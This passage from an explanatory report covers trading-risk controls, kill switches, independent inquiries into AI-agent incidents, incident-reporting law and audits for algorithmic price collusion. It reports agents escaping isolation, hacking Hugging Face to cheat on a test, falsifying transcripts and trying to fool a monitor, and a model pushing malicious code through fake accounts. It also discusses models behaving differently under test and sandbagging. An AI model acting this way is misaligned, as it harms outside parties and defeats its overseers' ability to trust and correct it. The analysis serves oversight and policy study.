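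Where a firm applies a limit also matters. Knight had checks in the systems that fed the router, but the fault arose in the router, after the orders had passed those checks. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that many of the ten firms it covered applied their limits at an internal gateway, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

Firms also have to keep the thresholds in their controls up to date. Citigroup suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. It raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the accident.

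Firms can apply these limits without knowing why a program placed an order, so the limits are well suited to opaque systems. But they catch only problems that a firm can define by a price, a quantity or a total. A program that misleads other traders with small, sensibly priced orders could stay within every limit.

### Testing and staged release

RTS 6 requires firms to test a program before using it. A conformance test checks that the program communicates correctly with a trading venue's systems. In a simulation, the firm runs the program through an artificial market, including periods of stress. The ten firms in the FCA review tested their programs in very different ways. Some added each new market shock to their test data soon after it happened, while others tried only a narrow range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations, and some did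 not understand well how the vendors had developed the algorithms.

Testing each system separately can miss faults that arise between systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for never testing how an order travelled from the trader's screen to the exchange. An end-to-end test with one data feed switched off might have revealed the default price of −1.

After testing, a firm should release a program gradually. Some firms in the FCA review began with small pilot trades and examined each one closely. Knight had also released its code a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This gave little protection because the stock exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the first real orders with the new flag arrived after the rollout had finished.

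### Kill functions

A *kill function* immediately stops a system or cancels its outstanding orders. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every venue it uses, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it, rather than for lacking a particular shutdown control.

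Staff can use a kill function before they know what went wrong, and Knight's staff would have done much better to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. Stopping has drawbacks, however, which may be why people hesitate. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever the router had already bought. Stopping can also leave a firm exposed if only one of two offsetting trades has been completed.

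The FCA's published findings from 2025 do not mention kill functions, so they don't show how quickly the ten firms could stop their programs. At Citigroup, the trader noticed a strange figure at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10.

### The yearly self-assessment

Both sets of rules also require firms to review their own controls every year. Under Rule 15c3-5 the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error that he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

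The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that firms' self-assessments under RTS 6 had improved since its previous review in 2018, although some firms had left out whole topics, such as outsourced technology. The FCA concluded that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they were sent. That is encouraging, but the FCA worked mainly from the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and Knight's compliance department had also concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. Two of the ten firms had to give the FCA formal attestations about their progress.

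RTS 6 also calls for compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. At some firms these staff knew too little to challenge the traders, even though most of the firms had written their own algorithms.

### Applying the controls to AI agents

AI agents have only just begun to trade. *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* (Business Times, 2026) described a first-of-its-kind bond transaction in November 2026. Three days later, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders were sceptical, partly because an agent might act outside human control. In the British survey of October 2026, 46% of firms reported having agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% reported having agents with conditional autonomy (*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, Business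 Quarter, 2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, still considered agents' use in the most important functions to be limited.

Order limits carry over best to AI systems. A cap on exposure works the same way whether a short script or a language model produced the order, as long as the cap is in ordinary code outside the model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this design among people from banks, technology firms and universities, some of whom thought the tools for such guardrails were increasingly well established. But an agent may also be able to send emails, move money or change a customer's account, and a limit on share orders doesn't restrict those actions, so the firm needs a separate limit for each tool it gives the agent.

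Testing carries over less well. Because an agent's responses vary from run to run, one successful test proves little. RTS 6 also relies on firms to recognise a material change and test again, but a supplier may update the underlying model without the firm changing anything. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, noted in a speech that June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that some models also behave differently in tests than in real use.

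Many firms have relied on a person to approve what an agent does. Breeden thought that having someone approve every action was unlikely to be realistic, and members of the consortium had similar doubts. Citigroup's pop-up suggests that approval can fail even at human speed, since a person approved the $196 billion basket twice.

One group in the consortium proposed four steps for when an AI system produces output the firm did not expect. Staff would identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then contain it with controls prepared in advance. That order seems sensible for slow failures, but following it with a trading agent could repeat Knight's mistake, so containment should come first.

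### Stops for a whole market

The controls described so far each apply to a single firm. Breeden worried more that agents at many firms might respond alike in a crisis, even if each firm's controls worked. Her colleague Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten market liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in November in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

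The Bank is studying herding with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' choices converge or diverge. The project began in June 2026 and has not yet published results. It concerns how managers divide money between investments, so it may reveal more about herding over weeks than about a failure that lasts 45 minutes.

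Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market with language models as traders and found that they consistently followed the strategies he assigned them. This is reassuring for a firm that wants an agent to follow instructions, but it could lead agents to buy and sell together if many firms give similar instructions to the same few models.

Breeden suggested that such simulations could be used to explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this as a research question and did not propose a rule. That September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had also called for a kill switch.

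An ordinary trading halt stops everyone and gives buyers time to return, as they did during the five-second pause in 2010. If regulators stopped only the AI agents, everyone else would go on trading with fewer buyers and sellers, much as happened that day when many firms' programs paused themselves. Regulators would also have to know which orders came from agents and which agents shared a faulty model. Members of the consortium thought some errors common to many firms might become visible only when someone compared the firms.

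Outside trading, stopping a model could do more harm than the fault. Breeden cited the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which crashed millions of computers, as an example of a protective measure that disrupted services. If banks used one supplier's model for payments, fraud checks and customer accounts, switching it off would look to their customers much like a cyberattack. A narrower switch that disabled only the agents' ability to trade would avoid most of this harm, but firms would have to build that separation into their systems from the start.

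Breeden asked whether important firms should prepare for cyberattacks by keeping completely separate backup systems or by arranging to take over one another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have done since 2022. Banks would need similar arrangements before they could safely stop agents that handle payments. Staff or simpler software would have to take over the work within minutes, and banks would have to rehearse the handover while they still employed people who knew how to do the job.

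## Outside inquiries into AI agents' behaviour

The regulators who investigated Knight and Citigroup could demand both firms' records. When AI agents at OpenAI caused a serious incident in July 2026, the outsiders who investigated it had only the access OpenAI chose to give them.

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat on it.

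### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI let in three researchers: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their terms. The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July.

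The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs.

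The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The published report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text.

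The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because the agent had used the main message board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

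The researchers mistook a recurring word in the messages for a project phase until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One agent overlooked a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described a plainly malicious act by an agent in the transcripts without making clear that it was malicious.

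GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. A different developer's model would have been better for at least some of the checking.

### What the inquiry could and could not establish

The researchers reconstructed the order of events and identified the models. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. The researchers found that agents had recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat. The agents had also tried hard to fool a check on their working that they believed OpenAI would run, although OpenAI had never set one up.

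In answer to OpenAI's own question, the researchers found that the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators of the 2010 crash, by contrast, did not have to consider whether a trading program had rewritten the exchange's records.

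The inquiry's terms left other gaps. The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not test how it would have behaved with different information. They never learned why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The inquiry also did not cover agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which was outside the agreed dates.

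In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their work might discourage firms from inviting outsiders after a future incident, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but readers still cannot tell which passages they would have written differently if they had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

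### The case for powers like those of air-crash investigators

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the Hugging Face inquiry as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved. They note that it was the only external investigation, and that it was short and narrow in scope, lacked access to the main model, and was subject to redaction by OpenAI.

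Aviation offers a stronger model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, investigates civil air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. It can take custody of the wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because the board needs their expertise, and they may propose findings, but the board writes the report. The board's purpose is to prevent further accidents, and by law its report can't be used in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to be defensive. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016.

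Such a board could have examined OpenAI's decisions as well as its agents. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in a system the agents shared. OpenAI opened a security investigation and paused some tests, then approved a restart on 7 July. Four days later, agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Ignored warnings were among the most damaging findings against Knight and Citigroup, but the three researchers could only report these dates because OpenAI's handling of the earlier problem was outside the scope of their review. They also could not check the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident.

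Wijk and colleagues think the inquiry sets an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in about two weeks after the last attack on Hugging Face, while its own investigation was still under way, and they published within a month. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts, provided more data when they asked, and let them question nine of its researchers. No law required it to do this. If the report on the first firm to volunteer had been hostile, the next firm might not have shared its transcripts.

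There is some evidence that the precedent is working. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and announced that METR would investigate them too. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was assembling transcripts for METR. It had missed the incident in its own scan of about 141,000 transcripts.

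But a firm with more to hide could ignore the precedent, and OpenAI excluded the subjects on which its interests and the public's are most likely to differ. The two approaches could be combined. A public board would need people with METR's skills and would still depend on help from the firm's staff, but the firm would no longer choose the dates and questions or decide what the public may read.

### Replaying an incident to find its cause

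Even an investigator with every legal power might not find out why a model misbehaved. Nobody specified most of what a model learned, whereas an aircraft part has a designer and a drawing that specifies what it should do. Two investigations published in autumn 2026 had better experimental access than the Hugging Face researchers, but neither found a definite cause.

Anthropic assessed its four incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models in July. In ten of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to its model Mythos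 5, and adds that AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic still judged the conduct severe.

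In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it attacked because it believed this, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident.

An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Separately, they gave it the same edited summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone real.

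After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The replays are therefore strong evidence against the simple explanation that Mythos 5 was misinformed. Investigators of the 2010 crash could not similarly rerun that afternoon with one fact changed.

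Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training.

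Anthropic had that information and did not find a definite cause either. For its September assessment of the four other incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5, it examined models and training data going back to its Claude 4 series. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate of biased reasoning did not rise as training went on, which suggests the training tasks were not directly rewarding such reasoning.

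Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's written statements. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but investigators should check it against what the model did.

Newer models behaved better, but the reason is also disputed. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.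 AISI's researchers found that the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and say they cannot separate the two explanations.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved in roughly 30%. Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested in both sets of experiments, but neither set gives a reliable estimate of how often any of the models would misbehave this way in ordinary use.

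### Experiments that only the developer can run

A model could also do worse work than it is capable of without reporting it. If a firm's staff suspect that a model does this whenever a task concerns safety, a single poor piece of work is weak evidence, since the task may have been hard for the model. The firm could give the model matched tasks, describe half of them as safety research and half as ordinary product work, and compare how much of each half it completes.

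A clear gap would be good evidence that the description affected the work, but it would not show why. To find out, an investigator would probably have to examine how the model was trained, which usually only the developer can do.

Anthropic could go further than AISI because it had trained Mythos 5. In its September assessment, it reported that adding more training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may account for some of the improvement in its newest models. This suggests a remedy but does not identify what caused the biased reasoning.

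A more direct test of a suspected cause would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour still appears. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, and outsiders could hardly do it without the developer's data and computers. Investigators can subpoena a firm's existing records, but they may also need the power to require new experiments.

### Which incidents firms must report

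OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published accounts of their own incidents. A legal duty to report matters more for incidents that a firm would rather not disclose, but the main laws cover only some of those.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

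- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
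- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The provision on deception comes closest to applying, because agents falsified parts of their own records. But it is doubtful that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Goyal and colleagues also note that the law focuses on behaviour outside evaluations. That is a serious gap, since the Hugging Face and AISI incidents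 and Anthropic's four all began in tests.

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It might have covered the Hugging Face case. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, now says Newsom should have signed it.

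OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen (2026) quotes the company's request that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards". Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, also call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models that include incident reporting.

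Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market, including models that score loan applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A credit model that illegally discriminated could therefore trigger a report even if nobody was injured. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules on which it depends, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring.

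Article 73 would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face case either. It covers high-risk systems on the market, and OpenAI was running an internal test, mostly with a research model it did not intend to release. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so its small part in the attack is harder to classify.

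The timing rules in Article 73 are sensible for opaque systems. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and in most cases no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so it cannot delay reporting until it has explained the model. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. A lender that discovers a serious incident involving a credit model it bought must immediately inform the supplier, and then the authorities.

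## Testing whether pricing algorithms keep prices high

Incident reporting laws only help if somebody notices an incident. When pricing software keeps prices too high, customers overpay but nothing breaks, and the firm may see only healthy profits. Its staff may be unable to tell whether the software has found customers willing to pay more or has stopped competing with a rival's software.

Researchers usually call a price *competitive* if no seller could earn more by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. In *algorithmic collusion*, learning programs keep prices above that level even though nobody designed them to.

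### How two programs learn to stop undercutting each other

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market, usually with two firms. Each program set one firm's price, with that firm's profit as its only objective. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

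They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s* and every price *a* it could charge. Here the situation was the set of prices from the previous period. The number estimates the firm's total future profit if it charges that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the program corrects the number for the price it has just charged:

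new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [profit this period + *δ* × highest *Q* in the new situation]

The setting *α* determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and *δ*, which is below 1, makes later profits count for less. The program usually charges the price with the highest number, but sometimes tries a random price.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled, typically after hundreds of thousands of periods. Prices ended well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. On a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits, two programs reached about 85% in the main example, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

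That response makes undercutting unprofitable. In this market each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential sales per period, each firm earns about 34 when both charge 1.92 and about 22 when both charge 1.47. A firm that dropped to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41, a gain of about 7. But if both firms then spent even one period at the competitive price, the first firm would lose about 12. After enough trials, the entries in a program's table can lead it to choose the high price.

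Some economists dispute this interpretation. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, quote researchers in the field who re-examined the programs and found too little evidence that they systematically learn to collude. Programs can also arrive at high prices by mistake. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which prices ended up above the competitive level even though the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not retaliate. Each program treated the market as fixed, although its rival was also learning, so it misjudged what other prices would earn.

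A firm that inspected its own program would find ordinary learning code and a table of numbers, whether or not the program had learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues could force one program to cut its price and watch the other respond, because they controlled both. A real firm controls only its own program and usually knows little about its rival's.

### Petrol stations and language models

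Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the same effect in real prices at German petrol stations. They could not see which stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. According to Hartline and colleagues, they found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market had switched to algorithms. In the 2020 version of the study, profit margins rose by 28% when both had switched and did not change when only one had. Better demand forecasting cannot easily explain that pattern, since it should have helped a lone adopter too. But the adoption dates are estimates, and the researchers could not observe what the programs had learned.

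A shop that cannot wait through hundreds of thousands of periods of bad prices while an algorithm learns is also unlikely to choose Q-learning. Language models avoid this problem because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a market modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, an agent received its costs, a record of up to 100 earlier periods and its own notes, then set a price and wrote new notes.

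The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. In the first set, they added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and in the second, that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's, even though an auditor reading it would see only a request to make money.

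To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars can raise prices. It may account for only part of the effect, since 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The main results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the competing firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

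### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids firms from conspiring to fix prices. Courts now require evidence of an agreement, as Hartline and colleagues explain. The Supreme Court has described *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high merely by anticipating one another's reactions, as "not in itself unlawful".

Courts can infer a conspiracy from similar prices, but only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently. They require this evidence for a practical reason. The owner of a petrol station can see the prices across the road and guess what will happen if she cuts hers, and a judge could hardly order her to ignore that when she sets prices.

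Two learning programs may produce the same prices as a cartel without leaving evidence of an agreement. Their owners never met, and may not know that anything happened. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law could instead ban programs with certain properties, because a regulator can examine a program in ways it cannot examine a manager's mind, such as by reading the code or running the program on invented market data. Hartline and colleagues doubt that either would be enough. A neural network's code gives little information about its behaviour, and tests cover only a small share of possible inputs. A firm could also hide the behaviour from testers, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

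The Justice Department nevertheless expects firms to understand their pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official there, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That demand is reasonable, but firms also need a way to meet it.

### Measuring a firm's regret

Hartline and colleagues propose to examine a firm's prices and sales instead of its program. Their test measures *regret*, which in its simplest form is the most the firm could have gained per period by charging one fixed alternative price throughout, given what its rivals actually charged. Over *T* periods,

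regret = the highest value, over all prices *p*, of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*ₜ(*p*) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

where *p*ₜ is the price the firm charged in period *t* and *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit it would have made at price *p*. Suppose a firm earned 40 a period by charging 10, and would have earned 45 by charging 8, its best alternative. Its regret is 5.

Regret exposes collusion because the calculation holds the rivals' prices fixed. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a firm that charges the monopoly price alongside its rival has a regret of about 7 a period, because it could have earned 41 instead of 34 by undercutting. The threat of a price war may explain why its program never undercut the rival, but the calculation leaves that threat out. A mistake by the program can also produce high regret, so the auditor does not have to decide between the two explanations. A firm can comply without its rivals' cooperation,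 since known learning methods bring regret close to zero over time whatever the other firms do.

The simple measure misses firms that vary their prices. Suppose demand alternates between busy and slow periods, and the firm would earn these profits:

| | Price 6 | Price 8 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy period | 36 | 45 | 40 |
| Slow period | 30 | 20 | 5 |

The firm charges 10 in busy periods and 6 in slow ones, and earns 35 on average. The best fixed price, 6, would have earned only 33, so the firm passes the test even though it overcharges in every busy period.

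The stricter version, called *calibrated* or *swap* regret, measures separately, for each price the firm used, how much more another price would have earned on those occasions. Replacing every 10 with an 8 would have earned 5 more in half the periods, so the firm's swap regret is 2.5. The stricter test still lets firms respond to demand. Business hotels may all charge more midweek, for example, because they know more people travel then.

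### What the auditor has to know

An auditor cannot observe what a firm would have sold at a price it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues estimate this from random variation in the firm's prices. The pricing program must give every possible price at least a small chance and record the probability with which it chose each one. If it charges a price of 8 in one period out of 20, the auditor gives each sale at that price a weight of 20. With ten possible prices and a minimum chance of 1% for each, a program could meet the requirement by choosing among all ten with equal probability in 10% of periods.

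The test may need a lot of data. With those ten prices and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 6.8 billion periods for a margin of error equal to 5% of the highest price, or almost 13,000 years for a firm that sets a new price every minute. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a useful test might need far less. Still, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales better. Their revised test no longer requires the firm to try every price. Where information is missing, it assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so the firm has to show that it competed.

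A more basic difficulty is that the auditor may know only a plausible range for the firm's costs, and the test uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. In the first example, suppose the firm sold 5 units at a price of 10, would have sold 7.5 at a price of 8, and paid 2 to make each unit. If each unit had cost 4 instead, the firm would have earned 30 at either price and its regret would be zero, so an auditor who could not rule out a cost of 4 would have to pass it. Similarly, in the 2025 paper's simulations, Q-learning programs with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely and passed when the range was wide. To narrow the range, the regulator would have to investigate the firm's costs, which competition authorities are used to doing and which does not require anyone to explain the program.

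### High prices despite low regret

Two firms can both pass the simple version of the test while charging high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang constructed a case in which one seller leads the other's learning program into high prices, both earn more than they would in competition, and both have low simple regret. A regulator would therefore need the stricter version.

Even requiring low swap regret is not enough to prevent high prices if only one seller has to meet the requirement. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) suppose that a first seller adopts a learning program with low regret. A second seller then draws its prices at random from a fixed mix and never reacts to the first, so neither seller makes a threat. With a well-chosen mix, high prices become the learner's best option too, and both sellers benefit. The researchers' calculations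 suggest that prices stay at or above about 74% of the monopoly level.

Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would have high swap regret and fail the audit, and that prices must become competitive if both sellers pass. This answers the objection if the regulator audits every seller in the market. But the first seller would pass while profiting from the high prices, and the second could truthfully say that it had only looked for the most profitable prices. Some firms would also fail because their software is poor. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good software is readily available and a firm has little reason to use a program that does not optimise.

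*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes an audit for regulators who do not know demand or costs. The audit represents a program's strategy as a network and measures features such as the average length of the paths through it. Three of these features correlated with a profit-based index of collusion, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.67. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in the index, so the measures would be better for choosing which firms to investigate than for proving a case.

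### RealPage and shared data

In August 2024, US authorities sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information, which the software used to align their rents. An exchange of secrets between competitors is much closer to an ordinary cartel than an algorithm that learns to keep prices high on its own, and investigators can trace it through contracts and data files. The authorities therefore did not need to show what the software had learned. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* notes that the complaint also accused RealPage of using its large pool of data to entrench its market position.

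The U.S. Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when it generates prices. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the company may not model geographic effects for areas smaller than a state, and may train models on competitors' non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old. Data that old reveal little about competitors' current rents. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and the Department says RealPage may no longer call landlords to collect confidential market data for its pricing products.

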